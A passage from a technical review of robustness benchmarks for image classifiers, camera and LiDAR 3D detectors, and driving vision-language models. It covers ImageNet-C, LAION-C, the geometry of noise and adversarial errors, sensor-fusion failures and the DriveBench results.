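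A companion set, ImageNet-P, measures how stable a network's labels are. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames, each slightly different from the last, for example shifted sideways by one pixel. The score is how often the network's top label changes from one frame to the next. Like comparing two runs over unlabelled footage, this requires no correct labels. When the image gradually changed in scale, ResNet-18 switched labels 15.6% of the time, which at ten frames per second would be about three switches every two seconds. However, many ImageNet classes are similar, and a switch from one breed of dog to another would not matter for driving.

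### Where current models stand

Robustness has improved greatly since then. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a 7-billion-parameter image model from Meta, trained on unlabelled photographs, and compares it with other large models. The researchers turned each model into a classifier by freezing the network and training a single layer on top with ImageNet's labels. DINOv3 reached an mCE of 19.6, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2. Two models trained on images with text, PEcore and SigLIP 2, reached 22.7 and 30.0 respectively. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7.

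An mCE of 19.6 corresponds to an average error of roughly 15% on the corrupted images. DINOv3's clean error is 11.6%, so corruption adds about 4 percentage points, compared with 37 for ResNet-50. The old finding that accuracy had improved without robustness therefore no longer holds for the best models. The comparison with 2019 is inexact because the new models received images of 448 or 512 pixels a side, while 224 was usual for the older networks, and because DINOv3 is several hundred times as large as ResNet-50.

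Small differences in procedure can also change the score. The published ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, but researchers can also generate the corruptions in memory and skip the compression. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tried both with a network they had trained on noisy images. At the highest level of Gaussian noise, it correctly classified 57% of the uncompressed images but only 10% of the compressed ones, although a person can hardly tell the two versions apart. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the images were processed in the same way.

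A more basic doubt is whether ImageNet-C still tests networks on unfamiliar corruptions, since models trained on billions of web images have already seen blur, noise and compression. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found pictures resembling the benchmark's corruptions in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images. They also found that recent models' scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off. A high score may therefore show that a model generalises well, or only that its training data included similar corruptions. Familiarity with common corruptions is still useful to a car maker, but it is not evidence that the network will cope with a fault missing from its training images, such as a broken image sensor that shifts parts of the frame sideways.

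### People and networks on the same images

LAION-C is a replacement for ImageNet-C designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web images. It has six artificial distortions at five strengths. One replaces the image with small tiles with similar colours, another rebuilds it from bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers cut from other pictures. The others overlay geometric shapes, shift strips of the image sideways as in a digital glitch, or brighten and darken the squares of a grid. The task is simpler than ImageNet's, with 16 broad classes such as "bird", "boat" and "car & truck". Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and found that the models' accuracies varied far more on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C.

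The LAION-C study also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, with a bonus for good results. Over 11,400 trials, the best models matched or beat the best people on most distortions. The models were clearly ahead on the stickers, the shapes and the grid, while people did better on the strongest vertical lines. By contrast, earlier studies of Gaussian noise and blur, which Hendrycks and Dietterich cite, found people more robust than networks, even networks trained on those corruptions. LAION-C doesn't repeat that comparison, because it contains no Gaussian noise. The best of 58 models is also a high standard for the network in an ordinary car to meet.

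Equal accuracy does not mean that people and networks fail on the same images. Li and colleagues measured the overlap with a statistic called error consistency:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a person and a network are each right on 80% of images. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If they actually agree on 80%, *κ* is 0.12/0.32 = 0.375. Even then, the person would correctly label half of the images that the network gets wrong. The values in the experiment lay between 0 and 0.4. An engineer therefore cannot look through a set of degraded frames and judge by eye which ones the network will miss.

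### What error under Gaussian noise measures

ImageNet-C uses random corruptions, whereas an attacker would search for the worst possible change, called an adversarial perturbation. Ford and colleagues showed that the errors caused by random corruptions and by adversarial perturbations are closely related.

Treat an image as a point in a space with one axis for each number it contains. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so *n* = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 axes. Scale each number to run from 0 to 1. The network divides this space into regions, one for each label, and an image changes its label when it crosses the boundary of a region. Suppose the boundary near a correctly classified image is flat and lies at distance *d*. The error rate under Gaussian noise of strength *σ* follows in three steps:

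1. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction. One can therefore rotate the axes so that one of them points straight at the boundary.
2. Only the part of the noise along this axis can carry the image across. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*.
3. The network makes an error if this part exceeds *d*, which has the probability

error rate = Φ(−*d*/*σ*),

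where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*.

The formula also gives the distance to the boundary from the error rate. If a network errs on 1% of noisy copies at *σ* = 0.1, then *d*/*σ* = 2.33 and the boundary is 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise is *σ*√*n* = 0.1 × 388, or about 39, which is 167 times that distance. The noise usually doesn't move the image across the boundary because its length is spread over 150,528 directions, and only about 0.1 of it points towards or away from the boundary.

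An attacker can put the whole change into the direction that leads most directly to an error. Noise with *σ* = 0.1 moves each colour value by about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the image, moves each value by only 0.15 of a step, which nobody could see. A network that fails on one noisy copy in a hundred therefore has an error very close to the clean image. A flat boundary would be enough to explain this, without any strange property of neural networks.

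Making the network much more reliable in noise moves the boundary surprisingly little.

| Error rate at *σ* = 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Cutting the error rate under random noise 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the distance from an image to the nearest misclassified one. A vehicle whose camera software has passed millions of random-noise trials could still fail when someone sticks a carefully designed patch on a stop sign.

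### Where the boundary is not flat

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. For each test image, they found the noise strength that produced a 1% error rate and searched for the nearest error with a standard attack, which follows the network's gradients step by step. Most images lay close to the flat-boundary prediction.

Some images did not fit the formula. In one example, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image "miniature poodle" at *σ* = 0.08. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack free to produce any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the network labelled the image "indri", a kind of lemur. If the boundary with "indri" were flat at that distance, about 38% of the noisy copies would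 cross it. The "indri" region is presumably narrow or curved, so an attack can find it even though random noise rarely lands there.

Errors can also lie further away than the formula predicts. This happened on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. One network trained this way on handwritten digits became more robust to small worst-case changes but no more robust to noise. The formula therefore gives only an estimate for a particular image.

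A related theorem holds for a boundary of any shape, but it applies to the noisy copies instead of the clean image. If the error rate is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −*σ*Φ⁻¹(error rate) of an error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With 1% errors at *σ* = 0.1, this distance is 0.23. For a given error rate, a flat boundary puts errors farthest from the typical noisy copy. A network that makes errors in random noise must therefore be vulnerable to worst-case changes on noisy images.

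This makes noise an easy way to check claims about security. Finding the exact worst-case input for a neural network is extremely hard, and attacks often make a defence look stronger than it is because the defence has merely hidden the gradients that the attacks rely on. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had failed in this way, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

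### Training on one kind of noise

*Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2018) gives strong reason to doubt that engineers can make a network more robust in general by adding noise to its training images, as they often try to do. Networks trained on one distortion surpassed people on that distortion but did very poorly on others. For instance, training on salt-and-pepper noise did not make a network robust to uniform noise, although the two look similar to a person. An earlier study, which Hendrycks and Dietterich cite, likewise found that training on one type of blur was not enough for other types.

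Ford and colleagues obtained a more favourable result with Gaussian noise. They trained the Inception v3 network on ImageNet, drawing a new noise strength between 0 and 0.4 for each image. The table gives the network's percentage accuracy on some of ImageNet-C's corruptions, averaged over the five levels. The corrupted images were not JPEG-compressed.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise |
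|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 67.5 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 66.4 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 26.4 | 39.4 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| JPEG compression | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 |

The training helped slightly more with shot and impulse noise than with Gaussian noise itself, so training on one type of noise can help with another. Varying the noise strength may be part of the reason, since the network could not adapt to a single level. The gains were smaller for defocus blur, and accuracy in fog and at altered contrast fell by about 6 points. A network that has learned to ignore faint detail as probable noise may also ignore the little detail that remains visible in fog. This is a bad tradeoff for a vehicle, because fog is a common road hazard. An overall score can hide the loss, and the Inception network's average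 accuracy over the tested corruptions rose from 45.0% to 52.6%. Adversarial training had the same side effect on CIFAR-10, where it reduced accuracy at the most severe contrast change from 85% to 55%.

Models trained on web images have been exposed to many corruptions instead of one, which answers part of the objection. But an experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that such models still do worse on unfamiliar corruptions than on familiar ones. They measured the accuracy of a large model trained on two billion web images on the six LAION-C distortions, before and after training it on them. Accuracy rose from 25% to 67% on stickers, from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines. The distorted images contained enough information for the higher accuracy, but the model could not use it until it was trained on the distortions. An engineer should therefore keep some corruptions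 out of training and test on those.

### From synthetic corruption to natural change

Cameras in use often meet changes other than added noise, such as a new country, an odd viewpoint or an unfamiliar model of truck. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether they did better on changed images than their accuracy on ordinary ones would predict. Models that did better than predicted on synthetic corruptions often had little or no such advantage on natural changes. The main exceptions were models trained on larger and more varied collections of images.

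Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) partly disagreed in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected new test sets, including real blurry photographs and artistic renditions of objects, and found that larger models and training on artificially altered images could improve results on them. The same methods did not help with some other changes, such as geographic location. Both findings can be true, because training on synthetic corruption probably helps most with natural changes that affect an image in a similar way. Training on simulated blur would then help a network with real blur but not with unfamiliar street furniture in another country.

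The table uses results from *DINOv3* and lists recent models' scores on ImageNet-C alongside their accuracy on ObjectNet. ObjectNet is a set of real photographs chosen to be difficult, with objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

| Model | mCE (lower is better) | ObjectNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 19.6 | 79.0 |
| PEcore | 22.7 | 80.2 |
| DINOv2 | 24.1 | 66.4 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 27.1 | 68.4 |
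| SigLIP 2 | 30.0 | 78.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | 33.0 | 71.9 |
| Franca | 40.0 | 54.5 |

The two scores are related, since the same two models lead on both and Franca comes last on both. But DINOv2 handles corruption better than SigLIP 2 and scores 12 points lower on ObjectNet, although their accuracies on ordinary ImageNet images differ by less than 2 points. Someone choosing between them by mCE alone would pick DINOv2, which fails more often on objects seen from odd angles.

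There is also some evidence for object detection. A detector built on the frozen DINOv3 network, the model with the lowest corruption error, also led on COCO-O, a version of the COCO test with the same classes in harder visual conditions. It reached a mean average precision of 66.4, compared with 64.0 for the best competing system, although all of them were nearly level on ordinary COCO images. This is only one model, and its advantage may come from its size and training data, which would fit Taori and colleagues' exception.

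For road vehicles, a corruption score is best treated as evidence about performance in conditions that resemble the corruptions. It gives little information about failures in clear images, where a detector can still miss a construction worker in a neon yellow vest.

### Noise that erases the object

Under all of these scores, an answer is wrong if it differs from the label of the clean photograph. This is fair only if the corrupted image still shows the object. If thick fog has hidden a boat, "boat" is no longer a sensible answer, and a low score at severity 5 may reflect missing information instead of a weak network.

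Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, proposed a way to tell the two cases apart. They call a change safe if it preserves the true label and unsafe if it alters it. The overall size of a change is a poor guide, because heavy noise can alter every pixel of a rose hip and still leave a recognisable rose hip. Their measure, projected displacement, instead asks how far the change moves an image towards images of other classes. The calculation uses 50 reference images from each of the 999 other classes, 49,950 in all:

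threat = the largest value of *a* / (*D*/2) over all reference images,

where *D* is the distance from the clean image to the reference image and *a* is the part of the change that points towards it. If a reference image is 80 away and the corruption moves the image 20 in its direction, the threat from this reference is 20/40 = 0.5. A threat of 1 means that the image has moved half the way.

They applied 30 types of corruption at five severity levels to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Noise and blur generally had a low threat even at high severity. Weather and digital corruptions at high severity, such as strong fog or a large loss of contrast, had a high threat and tended to remove most of the signal. These results support the objection for fog and contrast but generally not for noise, which it usually concerns.

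The low scores for noise are weaker evidence than they seem, because the geometry behind the flat-boundary formula nearly guarantees them. Random noise moves an image only slightly in any given direction. At *σ* = 0.1, in about 99 draws out of 100, it moves the image no more than 0.5 toward any of the 49,950 reference images. If the nearest reference image is 78 away, the threat is at most about 0.013. Noise ten times as strong would obscure most photographs, but without the limits on pixel values its threat would still be only about 0.13. The measure detects whether an image has become more like another class, and noise can make an image unreadable without doing that. More direct evidence comes from Muthukumar and colleagues, who looked at the corrupted images and judged that a person could still make out what mattered at high severity.

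The most reliable check is to ask people, as Li and colleagues did. They set the highest strength of each distortion so that either people or a standard network could only guess, which means that some of their images are unrecognizable to people by design. Their training experiment gives a different limit. After training on the stickers, the model still misclassified a third of the images, some of which probably no longer contained enough information. It may have classified the others using traces that no person would notice, so an image that people can't recognize can still contain enough information for a network.

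A tester can apply the same check to a driving benchmark by showing people a sample of frames at each severity level and reporting how many they label correctly. If people recognise 95% of the pedestrians at level 4 and a detector finds 50%, the problem is in the detector. If people also recognise only 50%, most of the loss may come from information missing from the image, which no classifier can be expected to recover. The useful output for such a frame is a warning that the camera image is unusable. This requires the classifier's confidence to fall along with its accuracy, as the 2018 Tempe crash illustrates.

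## Camera and LiDAR detection under 27 kinds of corruption

Many automated vehicles carry both LiDAR and cameras, and their detectors have to locate each object with a 3D box that gives its position, size and heading. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) extends the method of ImageNet-C to these detectors. It defines 27 corruptions, each at five severity levels, and applies them to three public driving datasets. The two it tests most are KITTI-C, which has a front view from camera and LiDAR, and nuScenes-C, which has a LiDAR and six cameras that cover the full circle. KITTI-C contains only 24 of the corruptions because the other three do not suit its data.

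| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Weather (4) | Snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight |
| Sensor (10) | LiDAR: fewer points, cutout, crosstalk, lost field of view, three kinds of noise; camera: three kinds of noise |
| Motion (3) | Faulty motion compensation, fast-moving objects, motion blur |
| Object (8) | On the objects only: fewer points, cutout, three kinds of noise, shear, scaling, rotation |
| Alignment (2) | Spatial or temporal mismatch between LiDAR and camera |

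### How LiDAR noise differs from image noise

An image has the same number of pixels in the same places every time, so noise can only change their values. A LiDAR frame is a list of points, each with three coordinates and an intensity. Noise can move these points, remove them or add false ones. Gaussian noise moves a point at (*x*, *y*, *z*) to

(*x* + *σz*₁, *y* + *σz*₂, *z* + *σz*₃),

with a separate random draw for each coordinate. The formula is the one for pixels, except that *σ* is now a length. At *σ* = 10 centimetres, the typical displacement is *σ*√3, or about 17 centimetres. The same kind of noise that makes a jacket look speckled in a photograph gives it a blurred surface, tens of centimetres thick, in a LiDAR frame.

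Missing LiDAR points harm detection most when objects are far away, because the number of points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. A pedestrian who returns 40 points at 20 metres returns four or five at 60 metres. Removing half of the points leaves a recognisable shape at 20 metres, but only two or three points at 60 metres.

Dong and colleagues simulate missing points in several ways. A density decrease thins out the whole frame. A cutout removes every point in one area, as can happen when a puddle returns no echo. Lost field of view removes a whole sector of the scene, as happens when something blocks the sensor's view. The benchmark also simulates crosstalk, the interference between LiDARs operating close together, by adding strong noise to a small share of the points.

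Other errors arise when software combines measurements. The LiDAR in nuScenes records 20 frames per second, and a car at 50 km/h moves about 70 centimetres during one frame. Software therefore uses the car's estimated motion to bring all points into one coordinate system. Small errors in that estimate distort the entire frame. The benchmark simulates these errors by adding noise to the car's estimated position and rotation.

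Combining LiDAR with a camera also requires knowing exactly how the two are positioned relative to each other. If a bump turns one of them by one degree, points 50 metres away land almost 90 centimetres to the side of the matching part of the image. One sensor's data can also arrive late. The benchmark imitates this by repeating that sensor's previous frame, so the camera and LiDAR data come from different moments.

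### Cameras, LiDAR and both together

Dong and colleagues average each detector's average precision (AP) over all corruptions and severity levels. They then express the loss as a share of the clean score:

relative corruption error = (AP on clean data − AP on corrupted data) / AP on clean data.

This formula needs no reference network, unlike the relative score of ImageNet-C. The table gives the mean average precision, as a percentage, of three detectors on nuScenes-C. BEVFormer uses only cameras, CenterPoint only LiDAR, and BEVFusion both. A dash means that the corruption does not affect the detector's sensors.

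| Corruption | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (LiDAR) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 62.8 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 54.1 |
| Gaussian noise, camera | 15.0 | – | 64.4 |
| Gaussian noise, LiDAR | – | 45.8 | 60.6 |
| Fewer LiDAR points | – | 58.6 | 67.8 |
| Lost field of view, LiDAR | – | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Faulty motion compensation | – | 11.0 | 27.6 |
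| Fast-moving objects | 20.2 | 44.3 | 51.6 |
| Late data from one sensor | – | – | 49.0 |
| Average over all that apply | 22.8 | 49.8 | 61.0 |
| Relative corruption error | 45% | 16% | 11% |

The averages cover 12 corruptions for BEVFormer, 21 for CenterPoint and all 27 for BEVFusion, so they are not strictly comparable. On the eight corruptions that affect all three detectors, the losses are 39%, 14% and 11% respectively, so the ranking does not depend on the choice of corruptions. Camera-only detectors were by far the most fragile, although BEVFormer, which combines all six views, lost less than two detectors that process each image separately, which lost 54% and 57%.

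Detectors that use LiDAR lost the most accuracy under faulty motion compensation and loss of field of view. Thinning out the points had little effect. Dong and colleagues suggest that LiDAR detectors tolerate many corruptions because ordinary LiDAR data already contains gaps and measurement errors, which the networks learn to handle in training.

Weather had a much larger effect on KITTI-C than on nuScenes-C. Snow reduced SECOND's AP for cars from 81.6 to 52.3 and Focals Conv's from 85.9 to 34.8. SECOND uses only LiDAR, while Focals Conv also uses cameras. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to the training data, because nuScenes includes rainy drives and KITTI does not. Absolute scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable because KITTI requires a 70% overlap between the predicted and true 3D boxes of a car, whereas nuScenes only checks the distance between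 their centres.

As in Possenti and colleagues' toolkit, the severity levels do not correspond to known road conditions. Motion errors reduced detection performance the most, which is a reason to check a vehicle's own motion estimates, but this result is weak evidence of how many detections such errors prevent in service. The evidence for weather is somewhat better, since Dong and colleagues found that performance in simulated weather was consistent with performance on real data.

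### Results from 2026

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, tested a newer detector, RoboDistill, on the same corruptions, along with versions that use only one sensor. RoboDistill's image branch, which helps train its LiDAR branch, is based on the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network trained on 11 million images. The scores are again mean average precision on nuScenes-C, and the last two rows are calculated from the individual results.

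| Corruption | Cameras only | LiDAR only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 65.1 | 70.5 |
| Snow | 51.0 | 65.0 | 69.0 |
| Fog | 51.1 | 63.9 | 68.0 |
| Gaussian noise, camera | 50.0 | – | 67.9 |
| Gaussian noise, LiDAR | – | 59.8 | 59.9 |
| Lost field of view, LiDAR | – | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Faulty motion compensation | – | 50.2 | 48.3 |
| Fast-moving objects | 47.4 | 57.1 | 58.9 |
| Late data from one sensor | – | – | 59.9 |
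| Average over all that apply | 50.3 | 62.1 | 65.5 |
| Relative corruption error | 6% | 5% | 7% |

The version with both sensors scored only 2 points higher than BEVFusion on clean data, but more than 4 points higher on corrupted data. The camera-only version did far better than BEVFormer. In snow, it kept 96% of its clean score, while BEVFormer kept 14%.

These figures overstate the progress on unfamiliar corruptions because Song and colleagues pretrained the image network to restore pictures damaged by the benchmark's own corruptions, at all five severity levels. ImageNet-C's rules forbid this kind of training. On KITTI-C, the extra pretraining raised the score in rain from 56.8, with the original Segment Anything Model, to 86.8. Part of this gain may come from training on driving scenes, which the original model had not specialised in, but the experiment cannot separate that from the effect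 of training on the corruptions. The paper also lists KITTI-C scores for faulty motion compensation, a corruption that KITTI-C does not contain. These scores are identical to the nuScenes-C ones, so they are probably a copying error.

Speed is another limitation. The most accurate version processes three frames per second on a data-centre graphics processor, and a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres between frames. A smaller version reaches 5.8 frames per second and has almost the same score on clean data.

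In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) report a more modest gain for LiDAR alone. They made a corrupted copy of every training frame, using six corruptions that only partly overlap with the 27. They then ordered the frames for training, starting with those where corruption least changed the output of seven existing detectors. Across two detectors, two datasets and three classes of object, AP under corruption rose by an average of 4.0 points, even though the networks were smaller than the originals. The result is encouraging because Dong and colleagues had found almost no benefit from several ways of altering the training data, but it does not show how these detectors would handle corruptions outside the six.

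### How fusion hides a fault and how it spreads one

The simplest kind of fusion merges finished lists of objects. Baidu's driving software, Apollo, runs separate detectors on camera and LiDAR data, matches their boxes by distance and combines each matched pair. If the camera misses a pedestrian that the LiDAR detects, the pedestrian stays on the list.

Toschi, Sanic and colleagues measured this effect in Apollo 3.5, an older version, in *Characterizing Perception Module Performance and Robustness in Production-Scale Autonomous Driving System*. They brightened camera images or raised their contrast, and in separate runs deleted 25% or 50% of the LiDAR points or moved the points randomly with *σ* = 10 centimetres. Whichever sensor was disturbed, the merged list stayed closer to the noise-free result than that sensor's own list did. LiDAR noise degraded the merged list more than camera noise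 did, because the LiDAR detects objects further away and on all sides, so it contributes more objects.

The same protection can hide a sensor failure. TransFusion, another detector in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, lost only 2.5% of its score on average when the camera images were noisy, a drop that an engineer watching its output would hardly notice. It lost so little because it relies mainly on LiDAR, and faulty motion compensation cut its score from 66.4 to 9.0. FUTR3D, which relies more on the cameras, lost 12.9% with noisy images but still scored 31.9 with faulty motion compensation. A car whose cameras have degraded unnoticed has lost its backup for the next LiDAR fault, so its software has to check each sensor separately as well as the merged result.

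Detectors such as BEVFusion combine camera and LiDAR data earlier, inside the network, where bad data from one sensor can distort the use of good data from the other. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) includes a test with intact LiDAR and degraded camera images. BEVFusion still did better than its LiDAR-only counterpart under most camera corruptions. With very dark images, its nuScenes detection score fell slightly, from 0.6928 to 0.6787, and it would have done better with the cameras switched off. The score combines average precision with errors in size, heading and other properties.

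LiDAR faults affect combined detectors much more. With part of the LiDAR's field of view missing, BEVFusion scored 27.2, although its six cameras still covered the full circle. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, scored 41.7. RoboDistill shows the same weakness within one design. Its camera-only version scored 53.3 on clean images, while its combined version scored 47.3 with the partly blocked LiDAR. With faulty motion compensation, the combined version did worse than either sensor alone would have. A system that detected the fault and switched to its camera-only version would have gained about 5 or 6 points in these two cases.

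Fusing camera and LiDAR data also makes spatial misalignment possible, a fault that neither sensor has alone. Misalignment roughly halved the score of Focals Conv on KITTI-C, from 85.9 to 43.0, but left the score of BEVFusion on nuScenes-C almost unchanged, at 68.4. Focals Conv attaches image features to individual LiDAR points, so after a small shift a point on a car can receive the features of the road behind it. BEVFusion merges the data on a map of the surroundings, where small shifts probably matter less. However, the two detectors ran on different datasets, so their designs may not explain the whole difference.

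Combining successive frames carries a similar risk. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using earlier camera frames when the current one is noisy, scoring each by the overlap between the predicted and true areas occupied by vehicles. The current frame alone scored 15.5%, and blending it with earlier frames raised this to at most 22.3%. Predicting the current scene from earlier frames alone scored 30.1%. That prediction cannot include a car that has just come into view, so the full system still takes some information from the current frame, with a learned weight that limits its influence.

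### Several corruptions at once

On a winter road, snow can fall while the camera lens is dirty and the LiDAR is slightly out of alignment. For two corruptions A and B, an engineer can measure their interaction as

interaction = loss under A and B together − loss under A − loss under B.

The interaction between corruptions is not always zero, so adding the losses from single tests does not predict every combination. In the published scores, BEVFusion loses 41.3 points to the lost field of view and 40.9 to faulty motion compensation. These losses add up to 82.2 points, but the detector has only 68.5 to lose, so the interaction must be negative. The sum counts detections twice if both corruptions destroy them.

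The interaction is likely to be positive, meaning that the combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses, when each sensor can compensate for the other. On KITTI-C, Gaussian noise lowers Focals Conv's score by 4.9 points when applied to the camera and by 3.7 when applied to the LiDAR. If these losses simply added, the score with both would be 77.2. When Dong and colleagues added noise to both sensors at once, Focals Conv fell below LiDAR-only detectors, which camera noise cannot affect. Those detectors scored between 59 and 75 under Gaussian LiDAR noise. The comparison is rough, because the joint test varied the strength of each noise separately, while the single-sensor scores are averages over five levels, but it suggests that the combined loss was larger than the sum.

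Few benchmarks test enough combinations to show such effects. The 27 corruptions form 351 pairs, and with five severity levels for each corruption there are 8,775 combinations, compared with 135 single tests. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024), a benchmark for networks that draw road maps from sensor data, uses a small selection: three cases with only the camera disturbed, four with only the LiDAR disturbed and six with both. The single-sensor cases are needed to calculate the interaction. Song and colleagues let the type and severity of corruption change during a drive, and RoboDistill scored 68.8 on nuScenes-C, close to its results in steady snow or fog. That setting tests how a detector copes with changing conditions, not with two faults at the same moment.

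### Very small changes to LiDAR data

A LiDAR detector can lose objects even without severe corruption. In *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, Zhou and Sun (2019) added 10, 100 or 1,000 random points to Apollo's input, all outside the region of interest (the area around the car that Apollo treats as relevant), and counted the obstacles that Apollo then lost. According to Toschi and colleagues, Apollo discards points outside this region before its neural network processes the frame. The extra points should therefore change nothing, so a lost obstacle reveals a defect even without labels.

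Whether these changes were realistic depends on which specification one applies. Range accuracy limits how far a measured point may lie from the true surface, so it does not cover a point with no surface behind it. The specification for such points is the false-point rate. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications in Autonomous Driving* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2025) cites a sensor manual that gives this rate as one in 10,000. A LiDAR frame has roughly 100,000 points, so about ten could be false. Adding 10 points therefore stays within the specification, while adding 100 or 1,000 exceeds it by factors of 10 and 100. The limit would differ for a sensor with a different false-point rate.

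Pham and colleagues designed their tests around sensor specifications. They argue that earlier benchmarks often use noise well beyond the normal error of a working sensor. The three LiDAR sensors whose specifications they consulted have range accuracies of 2, 5 and 10 centimetres, and they moved points by at most 2 centimetres in total. They ran five detectors on KITTI and counted the detected objects before and after the changes. In another test, they removed 60% of the points on each object, which is roughly the effect of repainting a white car black.

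| Detector | Change in objects detected, all points moved up to 2 cm | Objects lost, 60% of their points removed |
|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 17.5% | 23.5% |
| PointPillars | 9.6% | 20.8% |
| Apollo | 6.5% | 20.1% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 4.9% | 15.0% |
| TED | 0.0% | 9.8% |

The first column is for shifts drawn from a uniform distribution. With a bell curve, even TED, the most stable detector, had a change of 3.0%. Many of the objects that remained had moved. For PointRCNN, 14% of them shifted in at least one direction by more than 10 centimetres, which is five times the largest change to any point. Shifting all points on an object the same way often caused more large errors than shifting them at random, presumably because random shifts partly cancel out. Such errors can also affect the paths that driving software predicts for other vehicles.

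All of these shifts were within the specified accuracy of KITTI's LiDAR, which is 5 centimetres, more than twice the largest shift. A dark car returns fewer points because its surface reflects less light, not because of a sensor error.

In their smallest test, Pham and colleagues removed only one or two LiDAR points (the abstract gives two, the results section one). Only PointRCNN and Apollo were affected, and the number of objects they detected changed by up to 2.5%. Both detectors add up the confidence of all points in a region and reject the region if the total is below a threshold, so removing one point is enough to lose an object whose total is only just above it. PointRCNN also gave slightly different results when it processed the same frame twice, so Pham and colleagues averaged five runs.

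Range accuracy can't be used to judge this test either, because no point moved. Pham and colleagues deleted one or two real points from a frame of 100,000. They based the test on the manual's rate of one false point in 10,000, which is well above their rate of deletion, but a false point is an extra point rather than a missing one. The test shows that a detector can depend on a single measurement, but the manual does not establish how often a working sensor loses that measurement.

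Retraining on altered frames made the detectors more stable under small shifts, with almost no loss of performance on the original data. Retraining also helped with the thinned-out objects, but in that case the detectors found 4% to 5% fewer objects in the original frames. Pham and colleagues kept the training set the same size, so the altered frames replaced normal ones. A larger set with both might avoid the loss.

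## DriveBench: vision-language models that answer without the image

A vision-language model takes images and a written question and answers in words. Some developers want such models in cars because their broad training may help in rare situations and because they can explain their decisions. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers depend on what the cameras show. Their benchmark, DriveBench, degrades the images and, in one condition, withholds them. Many scores barely changed in either case. Often the model had been guessing from the wording of the question and from what usually happens on the road, so stable scores, which would normally suggest robustness, were not good evidence of it here.

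### Twelve models and 1,261 questions

DriveBench uses 200 moments from the nuScenes drives, each with images from six cameras. Its questions come from DriveLM, an earlier set of questions about driving scenes.

| Task | Questions | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 400 | Is the object at these coordinates going ahead, turning left or turning right? |
| Prediction | 61 | Will this object be in the car's path? |
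| Planning | 600 | What should the car do now? |
| Behaviour | 200 | How fast is the car itself going, and which way is it steering? |

Half of the perception questions and all of the behaviour questions are multiple-choice. The 15 corruptions cover weather and lighting, water or dirt on the lens, sensor failures, blur and transmission errors. In another condition, which the paper calls "text-only", every image is black.

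DriveBench tests GPT-4o, nine openly available general models and two models trained for driving, DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins, all from 2024 or earlier. Xie and colleagues report accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They also had another language model, GPT-3.5, grade every answer from 0 to 100. On the multiple-choice perception questions, it gives 50 points for the correct option and up to 50 more for the explanation.

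### Scores with clean, corrupted and black images

The table gives the grades of two models and of people, who answered only the multiple-choice questions.

| | Task | Clean | Corrupted | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Perception | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.5 |
| | Prediction | 51.3 | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| | Planning | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| | Behaviour | 45.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | Perception | 30.1 | 26.9 | 17.7 |
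| | Prediction | 49.4 | 43.5 | 5.6 |
| | Planning | 61.3 | 63.1 | 53.4 |
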